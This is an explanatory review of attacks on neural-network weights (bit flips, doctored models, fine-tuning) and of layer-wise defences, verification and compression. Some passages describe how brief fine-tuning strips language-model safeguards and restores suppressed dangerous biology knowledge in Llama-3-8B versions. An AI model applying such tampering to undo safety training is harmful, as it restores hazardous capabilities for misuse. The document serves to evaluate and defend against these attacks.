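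Some attackers can change a network's weights without breaking into anything. Many people download networks that somebody else trained, and whoever publishes a doctored copy can change every weight in it. Developers of open-weight language models publish the parameters, so users can change any of them. Some companies keep a model's weights private but let customers fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on as few as ten examples broke the safeguards of GPT-3.5.

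Weights can also change by accident, for example through radiation, which Wurm notes is a concern in aircraft and spacecraft electronics. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini argues that if a determined adversary can't cause a failure, chance won't either. But an adversary can cause failures that chance probably won't. ResNet-34's performance collapsed after small chosen changes to its weights, but hardly changed after random ones of the same size. A successful attack is therefore weak evidence that accidents are dangerous.

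Realism can only partly explain the focus on inputs, because some of the best-known input attacks are not realistic either. In the same talk, Carlini shows a photograph of a cat that a classifier labels guacamole with 99 percent confidence after a change that people can barely see. Carlini admits that this is not a real threat, but values the example because it points to something fundamental about machine learning. Khalid and colleagues write that most input attacks ignore the processing an image goes through before it reaches the network.

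Surprise may have mattered as much as access in drawing researchers to input attacks. Few people expected that an almost invisible change to an image could make a classifier label a cat as guacamole, whereas people already expect a machine to fail if someone tampers with its insides. This is speculation, but it would explain why thousands of papers have studied an impractical attack. Ease of computation is a poor explanation, since parameter attacks can use the same gradient methods.

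### Why a parameter attack needs a tight limit

An attacker with full write access could replace the whole model, so studying clever changes to it would have little point. Even access to one layer would be enough to ruin the model. In a plain feed-forward network, for example, setting all the weights in any layer to zero makes the network give the same output for every input. Every layer would be completely fragile by this standard, so ranking layers by fragility would be pointless.

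Parameter attacks are therefore interesting only if the attacker can make few or small changes, or has to keep the network looking normal. A Rowhammer attacker can flip only a limited number of bits, no matter how much each flip changes a weight. Someone who publishes a doctored model can alter every weight, but the model must still pass users' tests. Yu and colleagues' attack on robustness suits this situation.

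A small change to a network's parameters can still be easy to detect. Sun and colleagues recommend checking that the stored parameters have not changed, and an exact comparison with a clean copy detects a small change as easily as a large one. Keeping the L2 norm of the change small therefore helps an attacker hide only from people who test the network's behaviour or look for unusual weights.

Input attacks need a limit too. Someone with complete control over a picture of a cat could replace the cat with a bowl of guacamole, and then the classifier's answer should change. But researchers have a much more convincing way to set the limit for pictures than for parameters.

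### A yardstick for pixels but not for weights

A change to a photograph can reasonably be called small if people can't see it. Such a change leaves the correct label the same, so a classifier that changes its answer has made a mistake. Parameter attacks also leave each image's correct label the same, which makes the damage easy to define, but people don't look at weights this way, so there is no obvious size at which a weight change stops being small. Which changes count as small depends on the norm, and rescaling a network alters how large a change must be to have a given effect.

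Researchers who study attacks on inputs also share benchmarks. *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* plots the best accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images over time, measured with AutoAttack, a standard attack from 2020. Progress looked roughly linear up to 2020 and then levelled off. Budgets for parameter attacks have ranged from changing one bit to changing every weight by up to 10 percent, so few of their results could appear on the same plot.

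A clear target also makes bad results easier to expose. Carlini describes a published defence that kept 92 percent accuracy on ordinary images and seemed to do even better under attack. Changing one character of the code to reverse the direction of the attack cut the defence's accuracy to 5 percent. Carlini says two days are enough to find out whether such a defence works.

Hardware sets limits on weight changes that are arguably less arbitrary than a limit on pixel changes, such as the number of bits an attacker can flip, the size of a rounding step, or the tolerance of an analogue device. Shared tests are also starting to appear. *TamperBench* (2026) claims to be the first toolkit to combine tampering attacks on language models with standard evaluations. It measures how readily a model complies with harmful requests after tampering and how much general ability it keeps. However, it concentrates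 on fine-tuning, where an attacker's main constraints are usually data and training time, so it doesn't provide a common limit on weight changes for comparing layers.

Research on inputs has also spread to areas where human perception can't help set a limit on changes. In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection*, Nasir, Javed and colleagues (2026) attack a neural network that detects intrusions from measurements of network traffic. They allow each measurement to change by up to 0.3 after standard scaling, and argue that this preserves the meaning of the traffic. But the data include numerical codes for categories, and changing such a code by a fraction may produce a value that matches no real traffic. If researchers accept such a debatable limit for inputs, the lack of a perfect limit for weights can't fully explain why parameter attacks have been neglected, and habit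 probably plays a part.

### Studies of layers that attack the input

Even researchers who want to find a network's weakest layers often attack its input and measure how the activations change. In *Layer-wise Regularized Adversarial Training using Layers Sustainability Analysis framework*, Khalooei, Homayounpour and Amirmazlaghani (2022) keep the weights fixed and score each layer by dividing the size of the change in its activations by their original size, a ratio that Bakiskan and colleagues also tracked. A layer counts as vulnerable if its score exceeds the average by a chosen number of standard deviations.

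Khalooei and colleagues then trained networks with an extra penalty on the scores of vulnerable layers. In a small network with four layers of weights, they had used the score to identify the third layer as the vulnerable one. They tried penalising each of the first three layers with each of four methods of adversarial training, and penalising the third gave the best overall accuracy every time. With one method, the accuracies at six attack strengths added up to 505.8 when they penalised the third layer, 477.5 without the penalty, and less than 465 when they penalised the first or second.

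The score therefore has some practical value against input attacks, at least in a toy classification task. The evidence from larger networks is weaker, partly because the paper identifies the weakest layer of VGG-19 as the first in one passage and the second in another.

Nasir and colleagues use nearly the same score for their intrusion detector, which has two hidden layers. At the start of training, the second layer scored higher than the first (0.172 against 0.156), but by the end it scored lower (0.114 against 0.125). They justify the score by noting that a layer can multiply the size of an incoming disturbance by at most the spectral norm of its weight matrix.

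They treat a high score as a sign that the layer itself amplifies the attack, although the score also includes the effects of earlier layers. A low-scoring layer after a very stable one could amplify the attack more than a high-scoring layer after a fragile one. In the final network, the second layer reduced the average relative disturbance by about 9 percent.

The training method also has a problem. It multiplies each layer's score by an adjustable weight and adds the result to the loss, but training drove these weights from 1 to about −19, which turned the penalty into a reward for higher scores. The penalty therefore can't have worked as intended. Accuracy under a multi-step input attack was still 33.2 percent, compared with 28.7 percent for the baseline, but the extra classifiers that Nasir and colleagues attached to the hidden layers are a more plausible cause of this improvement.

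Scores of this kind can't show how fragile a layer's weights are. In the toy network with weights 2 and 3, raising the input from 1 to 1.1 raises the first layer's output from 2 to 2.2 and the second's from 6 to 6.6, so both layers score 0.1. They still score 0.1 after we rescale the weights to 20 and 0.3, although a fixed change to the second weight then changes the network's output ten times as much.

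A relative budget would treat these two toy networks alike but wouldn't remove the problem in larger ones. An input attack can shift a layer's outputs only in directions that the existing weights allow, whereas a change to the weights can shift them in any direction.

In a fully connected network, a change to the first layer's weights can reproduce the effect of any input attack on a given image, but only for that image. If the attack shifts the first layer's result by a vector of magnitude 1, and the vector of pixel values has magnitude 10, Evans and Tanner's formula gives 0.1 as the size of the smallest weight change with the same effect. Some weight changes, however, produce results that no change to the image could.

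### Proving safety when the weights are uncertain

Mathematical difficulty may also have discouraged some research on weights. When the weights of a ReLU network are fixed, deciding whether any input in a given region leads to an unsafe output is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. But once we guess which neurons are active, only linear equations and inequalities remain, and a computer can solve those efficiently. A network with no non-linear functions can be checked efficiently without this guess.

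If the weights are uncertain too, the equations contain products of unknowns, because a weight multiplies an activation that may depend on other uncertain weights. Wurm proves that the problem is then ∃ℝ-complete, even for networks with no non-linear functions. This means it is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers, which is at least as hard as any problem in NP and probably harder.

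A simplified version of the construction shows why. Suppose we want two numbers p and q with p + q = 2.5 and pq = 1. We build a network whose input is always 1:

1. A connection with weight p carries the input to a neuron, which then has the value p.
2. A connection with weight q carries the input to another neuron, which has the value q.
3. A further connection uses the same stored weight q to carry the value p to a third neuron, which has the value pq.

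We call the output unsafe if these values satisfy both equations. An attacker who can choose the weights can produce the unsafe output only by solving the equations, in this case with 2 and 0.5. Larger networks can encode much harder systems of equations in the same way.

Narrowing the range in which each weight may vary doesn't make the worst case easier. Wurm's proof holds even if that range shrinks as the network grows, in inverse proportion to any fixed power of the number of parameters. Many exact verification programs rely on linear constraints, so they can't simply treat the weights as extra variables. Wurm suggests polynomial optimisation and interval methods instead, although these may leave some cases unsettled.

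Layer-wise attacks on a fixed set of images avoid this difficulty. If only one layer may change, the activations that enter it and all the later weights are constants, so no two unknowns are multiplied together. Deciding whether a change within an L∞ budget can cause a mistake is therefore still in NP, as it is for input attacks. Wurm's construction, by contrast, needs uncertain weights in two successive layers. For exact verification, this is a good reason to study one layer at a time.

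The theorem leaves some cases open, including a network with a single uncertain weight and one in which every connection has its own weight and range. It also concerns the worst case, so ordinary networks may be easier to verify. An attacker needs only one damaging change, and a gradient search may find one without solving the exact problem. The proof appeared in September 2026, so it can't have influenced earlier researchers, though some of them may have encountered the products of unknowns.

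### Testing weights when attackers can only send inputs

Weight changes may be worth testing even if no attacker can ever make them. Che and colleagues point out that testers can try only a tiny fraction of a language model's possible inputs, since there are more possible strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. The worst behaviour testers find is therefore only a lower bound on how badly the model could behave. Engineers design buildings to bear several times the expected load, and Che and colleagues propose a similar margin for language models, using attacks that go beyond what an ordinary user could do.

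*Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks* (Casper, 2025) compares attacks on 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each trained to suppress dangerous knowledge of biology. Five input attacks searched for text that would bring the knowledge back, while six tampering attacks altered the model's weights or activations. In 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered more knowledge than the best input attack.

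The difference between input attacks and tampering attacks was often large. The method that best suppressed dangerous knowledge while preserving general ability had cut the model's score on dangerous biology questions from 70 to 26 percent. The best input attack raised it only to 28 percent, but the best tampering attack raised it to 66 percent. Someone who tested this model only with input attacks would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Che and colleagues found that 16 or fewer steps of fine-tuning could undo leading suppression methods.

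Tampering can also help predict which models are vulnerable to input attacks. Some tampering attacks, including pruning, tended to work best on the same models as the input attacks. Three underlying factors explained 89 percent of the variation in the success of all eleven attacks, which suggests that the attacks exploit related weaknesses. Casper concludes that resistance to tampering should be a priority for closed models as well as open ones.

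The results support fine-tuning as a cautious test, but they don't show that it will always find more than an input attack. All 65 versions came from one base model and concerned one subject, and future input attacks may be stronger. The test may also be too strict, because some of the fine-tuning used biology papers and could have retaught the model some of the knowledge. However, the small number of steps suggests that much of that knowledge was still in the model.

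These experiments don't compare layers. Full fine-tuning can change every layer at once, and the attacks had no limit on the norm of the change. Repeating the attacks on one layer at a time, with the same limit on the relative norm of each layer's change, would show where suppressed knowledge is easiest to restore.

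## Does knowing the sensitive layers help to protect or compress a network?

Knowing the sensitive layers sometimes helps. In two studies of image classifiers, treating layers differently gave better resistance to input attacks than treating them alike or choosing them at random. But when the weights of a translation network were attacked, strengthening only one fragile layer left the rest of the network exposed. Knowing which layers are sensitive should also help with compression, although average damage usually matters more there than worst-case damage.

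### Training every layer to withstand weight changes

The first-order formula for damage suggests a defence, which is to train the network so that the damage stays small. Sun and colleagues start from a weighted average of the ordinary loss and the loss after an attack on the weights:

(1 − α) Loss(w) + α Loss(w + a) ≈ Loss(w) + αε‖g‖_q

Here α is a number between 0 and 1, a is the gradient-based attack with budget ε, and ‖g‖_q is the dual norm of the gradient. The right-hand side is the ordinary loss plus a penalty proportional to the first-order damage. For an L2 budget, this penalty is proportional to the gradient's Euclidean length. On some tasks, Sun and colleagues trained on the left-hand side directly because it gave better accuracy.

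The penalty acts most strongly on the sensitive layers, even though it has no separate settings for individual layers. If layer A's gradient has length 1 and layer B's has length 0.5, the combined length is 1.12. Shortening A's gradient by 0.1 lowers the combined length by 0.09, while shortening B's by 0.1 lowers it by only 0.04. Making A less sensitive therefore reduces the penalty more, and nobody has to rank the layers first.

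| Test and L2 size of the attack | Ordinary training | Training against weight changes |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 accuracy, no attack | 94.26% | 96.12% |
| CIFAR-10 accuracy, 0.2 | 71.44% | 87.92% |
| CIFAR-10 accuracy, 0.5 | 13.77% | 21.42% |
| Tiny-ImageNet accuracy, no attack | 66.56% | 67.06% |
| Tiny-ImageNet accuracy, 0.2 | 41.79% | 52.51% |
| German–English BLEU score, no attack | 35.33 | 35.69 |
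| German–English BLEU score, 1 | 11.17 | 31.25 |

The defence also slightly improved performance without an attack, as long as the simulated attacks in training were small. Large ones interfered with learning.

Sun and colleagues measured these gains with one-step attacks, which can miss much of the damage. Zhang and colleagues extended the method to several steps. They attacked the weights K times in succession during training and minimised the average of the K + 1 losses, including the loss before the attack. Two steps worked best for German–English translation. For CIFAR-10 they used only one step, which makes the method almost the same as the earlier method with α set to a half.

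With an L2 budget of 0.1, this training raised ResNet-101's accuracy under a one-step attack from 82.8 to 94.5 percent, but under a multi-step attack of the same size only from 55.1 to 55.3 percent. Under a multi-step attack half as large, it raised accuracy from 89.8 to 95.1 percent. The 87.92 percent in the table may therefore overstate how well the network would survive a better attack. The result for English–Vietnamese translation is more convincing, since the BLEU score after a multi-step L∞ attack of size 0.0005 rose from 6.66 to 28.59.

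### Defending only the last decoder layer

Some of the higher layers in the translation networks were still fragile after this training, so Zhang and colleagues tried simulating attacks on the last decoder layer alone. The table gives BLEU scores after attacks on up to 100 weights, either anywhere in the network or only in that layer.

| Language pair and layers defended | No attack | Attack anywhere | Attack on last decoder layer |
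|---|---|---|---|
| English–Vietnamese, none | 30.64 | 16.54 | 0.98 |
| English–Vietnamese, all | 31.09 | 30.71 | 17.36 |
| English–Vietnamese, last decoder layer | 31.24 | 12.34 | 30.01 |
| German–English, none | 35.32 | 18.30 | 0.00 |
| German–English, all | 35.88 | 35.72 | 0.82 |
| German–English, last decoder layer | 35.44 | 18.10 | 22.45 |

Defending the last layer made that layer much more robust, but an attacker who could change any layer did at least as much damage as before. The defence is useful only if the attacker can't change the other layers.

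The last two columns aren't directly comparable. In the German–English test, the attack on the last layer could move each weight by 0.02, four times as far as the attack on the whole network. The local defence also used larger simulated changes in training, up to 0.002 per weight compared with 0.0006 for the general defence. Some of the local defence's gain may come from this stronger training. A fairer test would defend every layer but give the fragile ones larger simulated attacks.

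### Larger changes for earlier layers

Lin and colleagues tested a scheme of that kind, although their goal was resistance to input attacks. They built on adversarial weight perturbation, the 2020 method that attacks the weights and the images together during training:

choose w to minimise the largest value, over allowed weight changes v, of the average over images of the largest Loss(w + v; x + d, y) over allowed image changes d

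Ordinary adversarial training attacks each image in several steps, which is slow. A faster version uses one step but can lead to "catastrophic overfitting", in which accuracy under multi-step input attacks falls to almost zero within a few training updates, while the network still resists the one-step attacks it trains on.

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting*, tracked this collapse layer by layer in an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. They added random changes to one layer's weights at a time and plotted the loss. Before the collapse, the early layers were more stable than the late ones. During it, the early layers became sensitive first. By the end, they were the most sensitive, and the largest singular values of their weights had nearly tripled.

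They attribute the collapse to shortcuts, which are large weights in the early layers that defeat one-step attacks without giving real robustness. Removing the largest 10 percent of the weights in the first five layers lowered accuracy under one-step attacks by 22 percentage points, while removing small weights had almost no effect. Accuracy under multi-step attacks rose from almost zero to 2.65 percent, and removing more of the large weights raised it further. The multi-step result is weaker evidence for shortcuts than the one-step result, because 2.65 percent is still worse than guessing.

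Their remedy changes early layers more than late ones during training. The change to layer l of L is a fraction of the size of that layer's weights:

fraction for layer l = β × (1 − (ln l / ln(L + 1))^γ)

β sets the overall strength and γ, which they set to 0.3, controls how the fraction varies with depth. In a network with 17 layers, the first layer changes by the full β, the second by 35 percent of β, the fifth by 16 percent, the ninth by 8 percent and the last by less than 1 percent. The method also keeps each weight change instead of undoing it after the training step, so that the changes accumulate and the shortcuts can't settle.

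The next table compares this method with others on CIFAR-10, where an input attack may change each pixel value by up to 16/255 of its range.

| Training method | Ordinary accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One-step, no weight changes | 73.67% | 0.00% |
| Original adversarial weight perturbation | 88.47% | 0.00% |
| Same, but keeping the weight changes | 30.00% | 12.53% |
| Layer-aware, with an extra backward pass | 59.09% | 15.72% |
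| Layer-aware, without an extra pass | 64.83% | 15.69% |
| Ten-step adversarial training | 67.61% | 21.98% |

The third row is the closest to a uniform version, because the original method allows every layer the same relative change. Keeping the changes was enough to prevent the collapse, and varying them by layer then raised ordinary accuracy by at least 29 points and adversarial accuracy by about 3. Lin and colleagues tuned the overall strength separately for each variant, so a poor choice of β is unlikely to explain the difference. Changing only the first layer did not prevent the collapse.

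The layer-aware method took 11.8 seconds per training epoch (one pass through the training images), compared with 11.0 for plain one-step training and 59.1 for the ten-step method. Its main benefit is preventing collapse. Where a one-step method already worked, the gain was small, such as from 44.21 to 44.97 percent adversarial accuracy with a pixel budget of 8/255. Lin and colleagues didn't search for worst-case changes to the trained network's weights, so their results don't show whether the network also resists parameter attacks.

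### Training only the critical layers

Instead of giving layers different amounts of disturbance, one can freeze most of them. Gopal, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness with CLAT*, train a whole network on attacked images for 50 epochs, then train only its "critical" layers for another 50. They measure how far an input attack moves each layer's output, divide by the number of output values, and then divide by the same figure for the layer before:

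criticality of layer k = average disturbance after layer k / average disturbance after layer k − 1

The second division removes the contribution of earlier layers, which Khalooei, Nasir and their colleagues had left in their scores. Rescaling the layers still changes the result, even though it doesn't change the network's function.

CLAT trains one to five layers at a time and reselects them every ten epochs. Its loss is the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the disturbance after the chosen layers. The table shows adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10.

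| Network | All layers throughout | Critical layers, chosen again | Critical layers, chosen once | Random layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.35% | 59.54% | 54.22% | 51.44% |
| DenseNet-121 | 58.15% | 60.60% | 57.01% | 51.35% |

The choice of layers matters, since networks did 8 to 9 points worse with random layers than with critical ones. The choice also has to be updated, because training a critical layer makes it less critical. When the choice stayed fixed, the networks did worse than the all-layer baseline.

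The comparison with the baseline is harder to interpret because the baseline lacks the extra penalty. However, Gopal and colleagues also varied how many layers they trained with the penalty, and accuracy was highest when that number was small. This suggests that being selective helps in itself, probably because it reduces overfitting to the attacked images. Every method used 100 training epochs in total, and calculating the scores added about 0.4 percent to the training time.

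In ResNet-50, the first three layers that CLAT selected were 34, 41 and 48, well away from the early layers that Lin and colleagues had to disturb most. CLAT addresses gradual overfitting, while Lin and colleagues' method addresses a sudden collapse, so there's no reason to expect both to target the same layers.

### Critical weights can be the wrong ones to train

*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, published in July 2026, tested whether training could be made more efficient by narrowing it from a few critical layers to a few critical weights. It focused on super weights, the single weights whose removal can ruin a language model. The study trained small sets of weights in OLMo-1B, which has 1.28 billion parameters, and froze the rest. It tested the model on four-option science questions, on which guessing scores about 25 percent.

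| Weights trained | Number trained | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60.65% |
| Super weights | 100 | 25.30% |
| Super weights | 4,096 | 26.30% |
| Super weights and their neighbours | about 36,864 | 25.59% |
| Random weights in the same type of matrix | 4,096 | 64.18% |
| Low-rank update to the same type of matrix | 1.31 million | 68.77% |

The low-rank update (LoRA) adds the product of two narrow matrices to the original weights, so it can change every weight in a matrix together. Training super weights also lowered the accuracy of the larger OLMo-7B from 73.3 percent to the level of guessing. The control with random weights is the most informative, because it rules out both the small number of trained weights and the type of matrix as causes of the failure. But it was run only once, on one model.

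According to the paper, a super weight works together with the rest of its row and column, and changing it alone breaks that relationship. Another possible explanation is step size, because the study used the same learning rate throughout, and a step that is harmless for an ordinary weight may be far too large for a super weight. In one run with neighbours, the training loss rose from 2.00 to 201.92, and loss often jumps like this when steps are too large. Repeating the test with much smaller steps would help to separate the two explanations.

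It is also unclear how many of the trained weights were super weights. The paper describes selecting them by size in one place and by the activation spikes they cause in another. In a separate check on 1,000 pieces of text, only 58 positions ever produced the largest spikes, and nine did so every time. Most of the 4,096 weights were therefore probably just unusually large. Even so, the experiment gives a good reason not to assume that the weights whose removal does the most damage are the best ones to retrain.

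### How much can one prune before a prediction changes?

An engineer can also use sensitivity to decide how far to compress a network. Evans and Tanner applied their margin bound to a ResNet-18 while pruning more and more of its weights. For one CIFAR-10 image, the original margin was 2.55, and the logits could move by about K = 563 for each unit of change in the weights. The prediction can't change if √2 × K × the length of the weight change is below the margin.

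| Weights pruned | Length of change | Bound on the fall in margin | Margin after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0020 | 1.61 | 2.55 |
| 11% | 0.0168 (as printed) | 5.40 | 2.55 |
| 12% | 0.0135 | 10.76 | 2.55 |
| 16% | 0.0726 | 57.77 | 1.23 |
| 17% | 0.0914 | 72.87 | −2.83 |

The numbers in the 11 percent row are inconsistent. A length of 0.0168 would give a bound of about 13.4, while a bound of 5.40 corresponds to a length of 0.0068. The smaller length is probably correct, because pruning 11 percent of the weights shouldn't change the network more than pruning 12 percent. Both bounds exceed 2.55, so either way the bound rules out a changed prediction at 10 percent pruning but not at 11 percent.

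The prediction actually changed at 17 percent. At that point, the bound on the fall in the margin was 72.87, nearly 14 times the actual fall of 5.38. The bound was valid but loose for this image. Evans and Tanner had deliberately trained the network to misbehave after pruning, so we can infer little about ordinary networks from the 17 percent figure.

This test treats all the weights as one long list, so it can't show whether pruning some layers harder than others is better. In principle it should be, because layers can differ in how large a change they tolerate. If K is 500 for one layer and 50 for another, a change of length 0.003 to the first layer could lower the margin by 2.1, but the same size of change to the second could lower it by only 0.2. The second layer could therefore take a change ten times as large with the same guaranteed limit on the loss of margin.

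For low-rank compression of the last layer, Evans and Tanner give an exact condition instead of a bound. The compression discards some of the weight matrix's singular directions, and each one lowers the margin by

singular value × alignment with the gap between the two classes × alignment with the incoming activations

If the singular value is 2 and the alignments are 0.3 and 1.5, discarding that direction lowers the margin by their product, 0.9, which is enough to overturn a prediction with a margin of 0.6. If either alignment is zero, discarding the direction has no effect on this margin, however large the singular value is. If the product is negative, discarding the direction raises the margin.

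### Dividing bits between layers

Quantisation involves a similar choice, because a network can store some layers with more bits per weight than others. Each additional bit halves the rounding step. If rounding errors are roughly random, their average effect on the loss depends on curvature and grows with the square of the step, so one more bit cuts that effect to a quarter.

In a hypothetical network, two layers have the same number of weights and the same range of values, but the average curvature of the loss is 16 times as high along the first layer's weights as along the second's. We count the damage from storing the second layer at 4 bits as one unit.

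| Bits per weight, first and second layer | Damage in first layer | Damage in second layer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 16 | 1 | 17 |
| 5 and 3 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 6 and 2 | 1 | 16 | 17 |

Moving one bit per weight to the sensitive layer cuts the damage by more than half without using more storage, but moving a second bit cancels the whole gain. In general, a layer should get one more bit per weight than another for each factor of four by which its average curvature is higher. The calculation ignores interactions between layers, and at very low precision the errors may be too large for it to hold.

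Ranking layers by how easily an attack damages them could be a poor guide to how many bits each layer needs. A layer that is fragile only in a few directions, where the loss rises steeply, may need fewer bits than its worst case suggests, and a layer with moderate curvature in every direction may need more.

Training all layers in the same way to resist weight changes can also reduce the need to treat them differently. After Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-101 this way, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 4-bit weights was 92.2 percent, compared with 84.0 percent after ordinary training. Unlike giving layers different numbers of bits, this method requires retraining.

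### Guarding the most dangerous bits

The case for protecting only a few weights is strongest for random memory faults. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports 500 trials on OPT-125M, a small language model with 8-bit weights, in which each bit had a 0.03 percent chance of flipping. The model stayed close to normal in most trials, but in 26 its perplexity rose above 100, reaching 6,442 in the worst. The study also found single bits that could cause catastrophic failure if flipped alone.

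A rough calculation suggests that such bits are rare. The attacked matrices contain about 680 million bits, so each trial flipped around 200,000. If one critical bit caused each failure, a failure rate of 5.2 percent implies about 180 critical bits in the whole model. Spare copies of so few bits would take almost no memory.

Finding all the critical weights is harder, because different search methods often pick different targets. A defence that covers only the known ones could therefore stop most random failures but still leave an attacker with other good targets.

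*LM-Fix* (2025) describes earlier methods, such as WED and Aspis, that identify sensitive weights and add error detection to them. Its own check uses the repeated structure of transformer blocks. It detected up to 99 percent of single-bit flips and nearly all cases with more than two flips, and added about 1 to 7.7 percent to the running time. The model can then recover using small stores of redundant data. The severity of missed flips depends on whether they hit critical weights.

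### Protecting every weight against several kinds of attack

Duan and colleagues designed PARDEF to protect all the weights, because defenders can't predict which kind of attack they will face. It has three parts:

1. A secret key determines how to reorder and rescale the channels in each layer. The network computes the same function, but an attacker can't easily tell which original channels the stored weights belong to.
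2. An error-correcting code adds one redundant bit for every seven bits of the 8-bit weights. When the model loads, the code repairs small errors, and the system refuses to load a model with larger errors that it detects.
3. During use, the network classifies each image five times with slightly different random noise in its weights and averages the results. If the two most likely classes are too close, it runs 25 more passes and takes a vote.

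A defender can use the rescaling symmetry that makes layer rankings unreliable to hide sensitive weights from an attacker.

Duan and colleagues tested attacks that change a few bits, whole channels, or many weights slightly. They also tested versions of each that took the defence into account. The table shows the range of results over two networks and three sets of images. An attack succeeds when the network misclassifies an image that it classified correctly before the attack.

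| Attack adapted to the defence | Success without PARDEF | Success with PARDEF |
|---|---|---|
| Few bits | 71–85% | 34–41% |
| Whole channels | 80–93% | 40–61% |
| Small changes to many weights | 20–59% | 5–19% |

PARDEF reduced the success of every attack, but attacks on whole channels still overturned about half of the correct predictions. It covers more kinds of attack than Aegis, a defence designed for bit flips, but Aegis did slightly better against the ordinary few-bit attack. PARDEF also lowered accuracy by 1.6 to 5.3 percentage points when there was no attack. Its threshold should trigger extra passes for about a tenth of ordinary images, raising the average from one pass per image to 7.5, although Duan and colleagues describe the overall overhead as moderate.

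The PARDEF paper doesn't test whether concentrating the redundant bits in sensitive layers would work better than spreading them evenly. The answer may matter little, because PARDEF covers only tampering before the model loads. At that stage, a cryptographic checksum from a trusted source can reveal a changed weight in any layer, though it can't repair the damage. Knowing the sensitive layers is more useful once the weights are in memory, where faults can appear at any time and every check slows the model down.
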